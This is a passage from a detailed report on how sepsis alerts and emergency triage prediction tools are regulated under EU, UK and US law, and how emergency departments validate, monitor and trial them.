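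A notified body might accept a study like Bayesian Health's, which covered 7,732 encounters, as evidence of accuracy, although it would have to decide how much the missed sensitivity target mattered. Even class III status would not guarantee a randomised trial, because a clinical investigation is any systematic investigation involving human subjects that assesses a device's safety or performance, and this includes prospective observational studies.

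After a device goes on sale, its maker must keep collecting clinical data and, for class IIb and III devices, update the safety report at least once a year. Hospitals may find it hard to see this information, because only makers of class III and implantable devices have to publish a summary of their clinical evidence. A class IIb alert may have no public document comparable to an FDA 510(k) summary, so anyone buying one should make access to the clinical evaluation report a condition of the contract.

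### Alerts that a hospital makes for itself

American law leaves it unclear whether a hospital needs permission for its own model. EU law answers the question in Article 5(5) of the regulation, which exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses internally from most of the rules. A university hospital in Munich that built its own version of COMPOSER would need no CE mark and no notified body. The alert would still have to meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital would have to satisfy several conditions:

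- It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It must make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It must justify in writing that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance.
- It must document the design, the intended purpose and the performance data, and give the authorities information on request.
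- It must publish a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety or performance requirement that the device does not fully meet.
- It must review experience from clinical use and correct problems.

The condition about equivalent products will cause hospitals the most trouble as companies certify more sepsis alerts. A hospital cannot keep its own model merely because it is cheaper or because its staff prefer it. The hospital could justify keeping its model if a silent run of the commercial product on local patients showed that the product missed more cases or gave far more false alarms than the hospital's model.

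The ban on transfer applies between legal entities, so five hospitals that belong to one entity can share a model, but two separately incorporated hospitals cannot, even if they are on the same street. The exemption therefore limits how far an untested tool can spread. However, no outsider has to examine the evidence before the tool goes live, and the quality of the testing depends on the hospital unless an authority asks to see the file.

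### How the AI Act reaches emergency tools

The AI Act adds a second set of rules, which apply to any provider that sells AI systems in the EU, even one based in the United States (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a clinical prediction tool can become high-risk in two ways.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, and needs a third-party assessment before sale. A class IIb sepsis alert is high-risk because a notified body must assess it. In 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to software intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that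 functions such as convenience or service efficiency do not count. The change does not help the maker of a stand-alone alert, because the alert is itself the device.

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, regardless of how device law treats them. One entry covers AI for sorting emergency calls and dispatching ambulances, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A tool that suggests a triage level from 1 to 5 clearly falls under this entry. This avoids a difficulty in American law, where a company can argue that the order in which a nurse sees patients is neither diagnosis nor treatment. A sepsis alert is less certain to fall within Annex III. One that warns staff about a patient already in a bed probably does not, but one that the maker sells as a way to move patients up the waiting-room queue may.

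Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing to evaluate personal aspects, including health, and a model that scores each arriving patient would probably meet that definition.

The hospital-built alert does not seem to meet the test for high-risk systems in Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts it from review by a notified body. If the hospital builds a triage tool instead, that tool is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, and the hospital has the duties of a provider as well as those of a user.

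A provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, train and test the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy and known limitations. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For medical devices, the notified body checks these requirements during the device assessment. The requirements mostly concern how the provider builds and documents the system, and they do not include a trial of patient outcomes.

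The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. A hospital deploying a high-risk alert must follow the instructions, assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the alert performs. If the hospital has reason to think the alert is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell its workers about the alert before using it. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, which could include checking that the triage desk records vital signs in the form the model expects.

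Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell patients when a system makes or assists decisions about them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must assess how these systems affect fundamental rights before first using them. Patients may also be entitled to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A triage tool therefore gives a hospital more duties than a sepsis alert does, even when the alert concerns sicker patients.

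### The dates that the digital omnibus moved

Hardly any of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the first deadline. The European Parliament and Council of the EU blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

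The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products under EU safety legislation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* links the first date to Article 6(2) and Annex III and the second to regulated products. The August 2028 date therefore applies to the sepsis alert. A triage tool that is also a class IIa device seems to fit both descriptions, so its maker would be wise to work to the earlier date.

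Products already on sale when the rules start will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hospital could therefore use an older alert for some time after 2028 without the new protections.

The omnibus also made smaller changes that affect hospitals sooner. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now requires them only to take measures that support it. Deployers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This gives hospitals a clearer legal basis for checking whether an alert misses more sepsis in one ethnic group. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act duties for products whose own legislation already gives equivalent protection,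 which could spare device makers some duplicate paperwork.

### The proposed revision of the device regulation

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the device regulation. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices among the problems the revision is meant to solve. Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry, according to the Commission, and certification costs burden them most.

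Rule 11 is one of the main rules the Commission wants to change. The law firm Gleiss Lutz observes that the current rule leaves almost no medical software in class I. The Commission wants to match classes more closely to clinical risk and to the IMDRF categories. According to RAPS, a speaker presenting the change admitted that a table of risk categories is hard to convert into legal wording.

Commentators disagree about how the resulting text would classify software. RAPS's *MedCon don't change course based on proposed MDR IVDR reforms* reports that software would start in class I and move up only if it met one of several exceptions. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products that could drop to a lower class, some of which would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal, by contrast, says almost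 all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. Both readings could be partly right if the exceptions cover most products, because few would then remain in class I.

The sepsis alert is unlikely to fall into class I on either reading, since it concerns a critical condition and prompts urgent treatment. Its exact class could still depend on whether it "informs" or "drives" treatment decisions. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, argues that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. A vendor could say that a flag reading "sepsis risk high" merely informs the doctor, while selling the product on its ability to speed up antibiotics. The sales claim is better evidence of the alert's purpose.

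Reclassification would affect less urgent tools more, and it would also change their status under the AI Act. Covington's *European Commission announces long-awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) notes that moving software into class I could reduce the number of products the Act covers. A score in class I would not need review by a notified body, so it would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1) and could avoid most of the Act's duties. A triage system would remain high-risk because of Annex III.

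The proposal would go further and amend the AI Act's list of product legislation, as its title indicates (European Parliament, 2025). It would move the device regulations to a part of the list where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could instead write those requirements into device law. Device makers would then follow one set of rules, but patients could lose protection in the meantime if the Commission were slow to add the requirements.

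As of early December 2026, the revision was not yet law. Parliament's public health committee voted on its position on 3 December, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes that position as largely retaining the Commission's proposal. The member states' health ministers agreed their own position on 8 December. Certificates now last at most five years, and the Commission proposed making them indefinite, with periodic reviews. According to Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform*, the ministers did not support the Commission's plan to abolish recertification completely. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, so the current Rule 11 governs any alert a hospital buys now.

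TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, criticised the committee's position for reducing independent checks and exempting devices from the AI Act. Its *Medizinprodukte* made a similar complaint about the ministers' position and suggested lighter checks and lower costs for makers with a proven record of quality. Some of the association's members earn money from these assessments, so its criticism should be read with caution. But the objection has merit for prediction tools, because a hospital can't detect poor calibration by looking at the screen, and the notified body may be the only outsider who has seen the validation data before purchase.

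### Great Britain, Northern Ireland and NICE

The United Kingdom has two device regimes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, while Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU's older directive. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces both. The AI Act is not law in Great Britain, which has no general equivalent.

The 2002 regulations have no counterpart to Rule 11. They put software in class IIa or IIb if it allows direct diagnosis or monitors vital physiological processes, and much of the rest in class I. A vendor could argue that its sepsis alert only prompts staff to investigate, which would put it in class I and let the vendor declare conformity itself. That argument is weak if the alert continuously monitors vital signs, and an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, would then have to assess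 it. The vendor needs a clinical evaluation whatever the class. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, and will accept those certified under the current EU regulation until at least mid-2030. Many hospitals will therefore buy an alert that a European notified body has already reviewed.

A hospital that builds its own model faces fewer requirements in Great Britain than in the EU. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 mainly govern devices placed on the market, and MHRA guidance treats a device that a health institution makes and uses within the same legal entity as outside them. The hospital does not have to show that no commercial product would meet its needs.

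The MHRA plans to raise the class of much medical software to better reflect its risk and bring British rules closer to the IMDRF categories. The Commission is moving towards the same categories by relaxing its current rule, which is stricter. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* says that the EU proposals would bring European legislation closer to British policy. Part of the British reform has applied since June 2025, and requires makers to follow more detailed rules on monitoring devices after sale and to report most serious incidents within 15 days.

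The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme launched in 2024 to learn how to regulate products that do not fit the existing rules well. Companies, regulators and the National Health Service (NHS) work together on problems such as how to explain a model's output or detect when its accuracy falls. The first group of products included Lenus Stratify, which predicts severe outcomes in patients with chronic lung disease. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale, and hospitals should not treat it as evidence that the tool works. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission's recommendations are due in 2026.

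Whether the NHS should pay for an alert is a separate question from whether the alert can legally be sold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on treatments and technology, publishes a voluntary evidence standards framework for digital products. The framework covers whether a product delivers the benefits its maker claims in a setting like the NHS, which device law largely leaves out. NICE asks for stronger evidence from tools that guide diagnosis or treatment than from those that only help a service run. It also asks for evidence from real use and for the costs and savings. For a sepsis alert, the natural comparison is NEWS2, the score that British hospitals already calculate from routine vital signs. An alert with a high AUROC may add little if nurses would have escalated the same patients anyway.

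NICE can also recommend a product for early use while researchers collect the missing evidence. It did so in January 2025 for four AI tools that help clinicians find fractures on X-rays in urgent care. NICE identifies the uncertainties, publishes a plan for resolving them, and reconsiders its recommendation once the data are in. This approach suits prediction tools that have good accuracy data but no trial, provided that someone collects the outcomes. A plan for a sepsis alert would need to include counts of deaths among patients with sepsis and of antibiotics given to patients without it, along with the same data from departments that don't use the alert. Otherwise the NHS could reach the end of the early-use period still not knowing whether the alert helps.

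### The sepsis alert in each jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Likely class | Evidence needed before sale | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | II | Clinical performance testing under the special controls, for which retrospective data can be enough | FDA |
| European Union | IIb, possibly III | Clinical evaluation covering valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance; normally a clinical investigation if class III | Notified body |
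| Great Britain | I, IIa or IIb, depending on what the alert does and what its maker claims | Clinical evaluation under the 2002 regulations, or a valid CE mark; NICE's standards are voluntary | The maker alone in class I, otherwise an approved body; a notified body for most CE-marked alerts |
| Northern Ireland | As in the EU | As in the EU device regulation | Notified body |

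## Testing a tool in the emergency department when no trial has been done

The evidence for a sepsis alert comes mostly from other hospitals' patients, whatever the alert's regulatory status. A department that wants to use it must find out how it performs on its own patients, with its own laboratory delays and staffing. The department can learn a good deal without a trial. It should first decide what the tool is meant to change, then run it without showing staff the alerts, measure its accuracy in different groups of patients and choose a threshold. It can then switch the tool on in stages and keep monitoring it. Before staff see any alerts, the department should also write down which results would make it switch the tool off. Skipping these steps can have legal as well as clinical consequences.

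### Deciding what the tool should change

In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians to ask first what decision a tool changes, because a risk estimate with no linked action only adds a number to a crowded record. For a sepsis alert, the answer should name a person, an action and a time limit. A department might decide that when the alert fires for an adult who has had no antibiotics, the nurse will ask a doctor to examine the patient within 15 minutes. The answer should also name the comparator, which is current practice, including any paper score staff already calculate. The plan has failed at this step if staff can't say what they would do differently, or if they would have examined the same patients without the alert.

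A Dutch trial, MARS-ED, tested a score that had no such link to a decision. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the risk of death within 31 days from age, sex and early laboratory results. In three hospitals outside Maastricht, its AUROC had been between 0.88 and 0.98. The team then randomised emergency patients in Maastricht to care with or without the score, and published the results in December 2025. ReachMD reports that the AUROC was 0.84 and that doctors changed the treatment plan for one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. The doctors saw the score only after making a preliminary plan, and they cannot tell what to do next from a high risk of death within a month.

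### Running it silently on enough patients

During the silent run, the software needs to store every hidden score with its time and inputs. The maker should not change the model during the run, or the results will come from a mixture of versions. The first problems to appear are usually data faults, such as patients with no score, temperatures in the wrong units, or blood results that reach the model after the doctor has acted on them.

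The run also shows how a tool's accuracy would affect the department's workload. The table assumes that 3% of visits involve sepsis, so 30 of every 1,000 patients have it and 970 do not. The second tool has roughly the accuracy that researchers measured for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model.

| Per 1,000 visits | 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 33% sensitivity, 83% specificity |
|---|---|---|
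| Sepsis cases caught | 24 | 10 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 6 | 20 |
| False alarms | 97 | 165 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 20% | 6% |

In a department with 150 visits a day, the first tool would give about 18 alerts, 15 of them false. The second tool would give about 26, of which one or two would be correct.

The silent run must be long enough to include the required number of sepsis cases, however many visits that takes. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 patients with sepsis. If 3% of visits involve sepsis, the department will see that many in about 8,200 visits, which takes eight weeks at 150 visits a day. Those visits also include nearly 8,000 patients without sepsis, enough to estimate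 specificity to within a percentage point, so specificity needs no separate calculation.

Someone who hasn't seen the scores then has to decide which patients had sepsis. Physicians can read the charts of everyone the first tool flagged, about 990 people, but the other 7,200 are too many to read, and a small random sample of them can mislead. If the tool missed 49 cases and reviewers read a tenth of the unflagged charts, they would find about five cases on average. If by chance they found three, they would estimate the sensitivity at 87%, and if they found eight, at 71%. It is more efficient to read the chart of every unflagged patient who received antibiotics, went to intensive care, returned within three days or died, and to sample the rest.

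The reviewers should also record when staff first suspected sepsis, because an alert that fires after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is accurate but too late to help.

### What outside testing found in the Epic Sepsis Model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of American hospitals had already installed it. The model had a low AUROC of 0.63, and it produced alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Those counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The predictive value would be only 6% in the emergency department described in the table, because sepsis was more than twice as common among the Michigan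 inpatients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, so it added little to what staff already knew.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined the outcome. Its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model's predictions counted as correct even when doctors had recognised the sepsis too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a reported accuracy of 87% that fell to 53% when researchers counted only predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

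The Michigan patients had already been admitted to hospital. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 emergency department visits to two county hospitals in Houston during 2023. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, the figures were 41.5% and 31.4%. The 14.7% is rough because it compares cases caught within six hours with cases missed at any time. For an emergency department, the more important finding is that in half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

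Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four health systems on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The new version did better than the first at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

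The 60% figure overstates the tool's performance in an emergency department because it leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the tool gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases.

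The alerts were live in both studies, which may have inflated the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. A hospital in that position can at least run the new version silently before switching, while the old one keeps alerting.

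### Measuring accuracy in different groups of patients

A tool can perform well on average but badly for older patients, for people who don't speak the triage nurse's language or for one ethnic group. Sometimes the cause is an inaccurate input. Abdelqader and colleagues note that pulse oximeters miss low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and any model that uses their readings is affected by that error.

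The tool's sensitivity is hard to measure in small groups of patients. If a group accounts for a tenth of visits and has the usual rate of sepsis, an 8,200-visit run will include about 25 of its sepsis cases, giving a margin of error of 16 points either way. Narrowing that margin to five points would take 82,000 visits. The department should therefore choose a few groups in advance, pool its data with other hospitals if it can, and read the charts if it finds a large gap between groups. The lack of a statistically significant gap does not prove that the tool is fair.

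A department checking whether a tool works equally well across patient groups should compare each group's sensitivity and false alarms at the threshold it plans to use. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no sign that the second version of Epic's sepsis model performed disproportionately worse for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but they compared AUROCs. Two groups can have the same AUROC even if one has lower scores throughout, and a single threshold will then miss a larger share of that group's sepsis cases.

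### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that works at one hospital may be wrong at another. To catch 60% of cases with the second version of Epic's tool, the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A hospital that copied the threshold of 37 could miss far more cases than it expected.

The choice depends on how many false alarms a department will accept to catch one more case. Abdelqader and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit, which is the number of cases caught minus a penalty for each false alarm. Suppose the department will accept 19 unnecessary assessments to catch one case, so the penalty for each false alarm is a nineteenth of a case. Per 1,000 visits, the first tool in the table scores 24 − 97/19, or about 19. The second scores about 1. Assessing every patient for sepsis scores −21, and having no tool scores zero. If staff are stretched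 and will accept only nine unnecessary assessments per case, the first tool still scores 13, but the second falls to −8, which is worse than having no tool.

The department can use data from the silent run to make this calculation for every possible threshold. If no threshold improves on current practice at a workload the staff can manage, the tool has failed, even if its AUROC is high.

### Switching it on, and deciding when to switch it off

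A sensible approach is to start in one area of the department, send alerts to one experienced nurse on each shift, and expand only after reviewing the results. The problems at this stage mostly involve how staff use the tool. They may ignore the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. Saleem and colleagues cite research in 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found model outputs harder to interpret, so junior staff may need more help. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated, reduces interruptions considerably but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

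Monitoring should cover what staff do as well as what the model predicts. Kshatri suggests tracking the time to blood tests and antibiotics, the number of alerts, and any increase in overtreatment or inequity. Overtreatment is easy to overlook because a team measuring how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics may never count the antibiotics it gave to patients without an infection.

The department should set its stopping limits before the tool goes live, while nobody's reputation depends on its success. The limits below are examples for a department that has 150 visits a day and has chosen the first tool in the table.

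| What the department counts | Result that pauses the tool |
|---|---|
| Visits with no score | More than 5% in any week |
| Sensitivity, from chart review | Below 70% in any month |
| Alerts | More than 25 a day for a week, against an expected 18 |
| Alerts that staff answer within an hour | Fewer than half for two weeks |
| Antibiotics given to patients without infection | A fifth more than during the silent run |
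| Deaths after a low score | Any that reviewers attribute to reliance on the score |

A limit set too close to the expected result will trigger by chance. This department sees about 135 sepsis cases a month. If the tool's true sensitivity stayed at 80%, the monthly figure would fall below 78% in more than one month in four, but below 70% in fewer than one month in 100. A slow decline takes longer to detect with the looser limit, so the department should also look at the trend over several months.

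### Why the TREWS comparison cannot prove benefit

Even careful monitoring does not show whether a tool helps patients, because every monitored patient had the tool. The 2022 study of TREWS in *Nature Medicine*, perhaps the best-known evidence for any sepsis alert, has this limitation. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts got a prompt response than among patients whose alerts did not, which CIDRAP reports as an 18% lower chance of death. Some accounts, including *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, call the study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a late response.

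Crowding alone could produce such a difference. Suppose an alert that does nothing fires for 1,000 patients, half on quiet shifts and half on crowded ones. On quiet shifts, staff answer 80% of alerts promptly and 11% of patients die. On crowded shifts, they answer 40% promptly and 19% die, because all care is slower. Mortality would then be 13.7% among patients with a prompt response and 17.0% among the rest, a difference of 3.3 points even though the tool had no benefit. The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but could adjust only for what the records contained. If doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients, the bias would instead make prompt responses look less beneficial than they are. Even an unbiased comparison would show only the value of responding promptly to an alert, not the value of installing TREWS.

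A hospital that has already switched a tool on can get a better comparison by looking at patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 60, a patient who scores 61 is probably much like one who scores 59, but only the first triggers an alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that used this method on a deterioration alert and found that escalations of care were 10.4 percentage points less frequent with the alert. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients are usually far above it.

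### What recent randomised trials found

Few randomised trials have tested emergency alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim et al., 2024), the meta-analysis that Kshatri cites for a 19% lower risk of death, included only one randomised trial among its 22 studies. The apparent benefit therefore comes mostly from studies with the same kinds of weakness as the COMPOSER and TREWS evaluations.

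*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (Scott et al., 2025) reports the most informative recent trial, which introduced a machine learning alert in four children's emergency departments over five ten-week periods. The alert warned staff about children who were not yet in shock but were at high risk of it. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every department starts without the tool and researchers randomise the order in which departments get it. Among 1,331 children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% of those seen while the alert was on received antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9% of those seen while it was off. The proportion who went into shock did not differ significantly either.

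Staff nevertheless described the alert as valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months later. A hospital that relied on a staff survey would have judged it a success. The trial could not rule out a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm, because the adjusted odds ratio for prompt treatment was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.88.

Other trials have had better results, mostly outside the emergency department. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) randomised the care of 15,965 hospital patients. Doctors in the alert group were warned when software judged from an electrocardiogram that a patient was at high risk of death. Mortality, the trial's main outcome, was lower in that group. The SCREEN trial, described by Critical Care Reviews, tested a sepsis alert on the wards of five hospitals in a stepped-wedge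 design. The alert used a simple bedside score rather than machine learning, and mortality was lower when it was on. Together, the trials suggest that alerts can save lives, but that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its alerts will.

### Singapore's case against a trial

The Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), developed at the Duke-NUS medical school in Singapore, estimates an emergency patient's risk of death within 30 days. It adds up points for age, heart rate, breathing rate, two blood pressure readings and any history of cancer. In a test on the records of 42,676 patients, it predicted death better than the national triage scale, which nurses use to sort patients into four priority levels. In *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Duke-NUS, explain why the SERP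 team judged a randomised trial infeasible and defend the team's alternative.

The team proposed a six-month silent run. If that went well, nurses would assign a triage level as usual and then see the score. The tool would suggest moving the patient up one level if the score was 26 or more out of 59, and down one level if it was lower. The nurse would make the final decision.

The team rejected a trial partly because of blinding. Triage depends on the nurse's judgement, so a trial of SERP alone against the national scale would not show how nurses use the score in practice. This is a good argument against that trial, but nobody plans to use SERP alone, so the useful comparison is between departments whose nurses have both the scale and the score and departments whose nurses have only the scale. Nurses would know which group they were in, but their reactions to the score are part of what the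 trial should measure. Blinding matters more for the people who assess outcomes, and a death is difficult to misjudge. Software can also calculate the score in every department and hide it in the comparison group, as SCREEN did with its alerts.

Consent is a more serious obstacle. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues say that Singapore's rules for emergency trials allow a waiver only if two senior physicians certify it, which is unworkable at a triage desk. They add that asking each patient would slow triage and that the sickest would be least likely to agree. Randomising whole departments avoids assigning patients one by one, but it doesn't by itself remove a legal duty to obtain consent. If Singapore's rules apply to such a trial, the consent requirement may be the team's best reason for not running one. Randomising individual emergency patients is possible elsewhere. RT Magazine reports that MetroHealth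 in Cleveland did so with a sepsis alert for five months in 2019.

The team also worries that waiting for a trial would prolong delays and overcrowding that SERP might relieve. In a stepped-wedge trial, every department gets the tool, and the last one waits only as long as the trial lasts, which was less than a year in the children's trial. Few hospital groups can install software everywhere on the same day, so some departments would wait anyway. The wait also does harm only if the tool works, which the trial is meant to test.

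Hospitals and companies are most likely to object to the cost of a trial, although cost is not among the Singapore team's main reasons. A stepped-wedge trial can be fairly cheap, because the hospitals are already paying for the rollout and can take most outcomes from their records. RAPIDx AI, the chest-pain trial, covered six city and six rural departments in South Australia (Medical Xpress, 2024), so such trials are not confined to large teaching hospitals.

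Detecting a difference in deaths is harder. Patients in the same department resemble one another, so a trial that randomises departments needs more patients than one that randomises individuals. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of patients per department and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. With 100 sepsis patients per department and an ICC of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99. A trial that would otherwise need 8,100 sepsis patients to detect COMPOSER's estimated effect then needs about 16,100, from some 160 departments. A stepped-wedge trial may need fewer, because each department also serves as its own comparison, but the objection about cost is still strong for a trial that measures deaths.

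Model drift, the change in a tool's accuracy over time, is a weak reason not to run a trial, although critics also point out that it may make the result out of date when it appears. Researchers can keep the version fixed during the trial, or test the tool together with a stated plan for updating it. Drift is a good reason to keep monitoring the tool after the trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, more departments have the tool in the later months, so researchers must adjust for calendar time. Otherwise, if sepsis care is improving everywhere, they will credit the tool with that improvement. Drift is an even bigger problem for a before-and-after study, because every department has the tool in the later period.

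Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also argue that a prediction can fulfil itself, which supports trials more strongly than they acknowledge. If doctors withhold care from a patient because the score predicts death, the patient may die and the prediction will look correct. Comparing deaths between departments with and without the score can reveal this error, which checking accuracy cannot do. Under the Singapore plan, the opposite effect seems more likely. A high score moves a patient up the queue, and prompt care may save the patient, making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

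The suggestion to move patients down is the riskiest part of the plan, because a patient can need urgent care without being likely to die within 30 days. A young man with a twisted testicle has almost no risk of dying but may lose the testicle if he waits for hours, and SERP would probably suggest a lower priority for him. The nurse can reject the suggestion, but a busy nurse might accept it. The team considered a version that only moves patients up. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues prefer the two-way version because it predicted deaths slightly better on past records, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.812, and because the upward-only version would put more patients in the top category and worsen crowding. Neither AUROC measures harm to patients who were never likely to die.

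Requiring a mortality trial of every tool before any hospital uses it would keep out some useful tools, because hardly anyone could afford to comply. The case against trials is much weaker when a hospital group is about to install a tool in several departments, because randomising the order of installation adds little expense and produces evidence that the group cannot get once every department has the tool. Regulators or insurers could reasonably require randomisation then, especially for tools that recommend less care for some patients. A single hospital can switch an alert on and off in randomly chosen weeks, although staff who have learned from the alert will carry some of its effect into the weeks without it.

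### When testing counts as research

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many hospitals apply it more widely. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A department that runs a tool silently to decide whether to use it is usually doing quality improvement, which does not need approval from an institutional review board. A plan to publish the results does not by itself make this work research. But if the purpose is to tell other hospitals whether the tool works, it probably is research, and this is hard to deny if departments are randomised for that purpose. The boundary is still unclear, and the report of MetroHealth's randomised study called it a quality improvement initiative.

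A review board can waive the need for each patient's consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, the waiver will not harm patients' rights or welfare, and some further conditions are met. The boards that reviewed the evaluation of Epic's second version waived consent because they judged the risk to be minimal. A silent run should normally qualify too, because nobody acts on the score.

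The FDA has its own rules for studies of a device's safety or effectiveness, and they apply regardless of who funds the study. Calling a test of an uncleared sepsis alert "quality improvement" does not by itself exempt a hospital from these rules. Since January 2024, 21 CFR 50.22 has allowed institutional review boards to waive consent for minimal-risk studies under the FDA's rules, on nearly the same terms as the Common Rule.

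Riskier studies may qualify for the emergency research exception in 21 CFR 50.24, which regulators wrote for treatments such as those given during cardiac arrest. Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and their condition must prevent them from consenting. The study must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, and the intervention must be needed before researchers can obtain consent from a representative. The researchers must also obtain the FDA's authorisation, consult the community, announce the study publicly and set up an independent committee to monitor the data.

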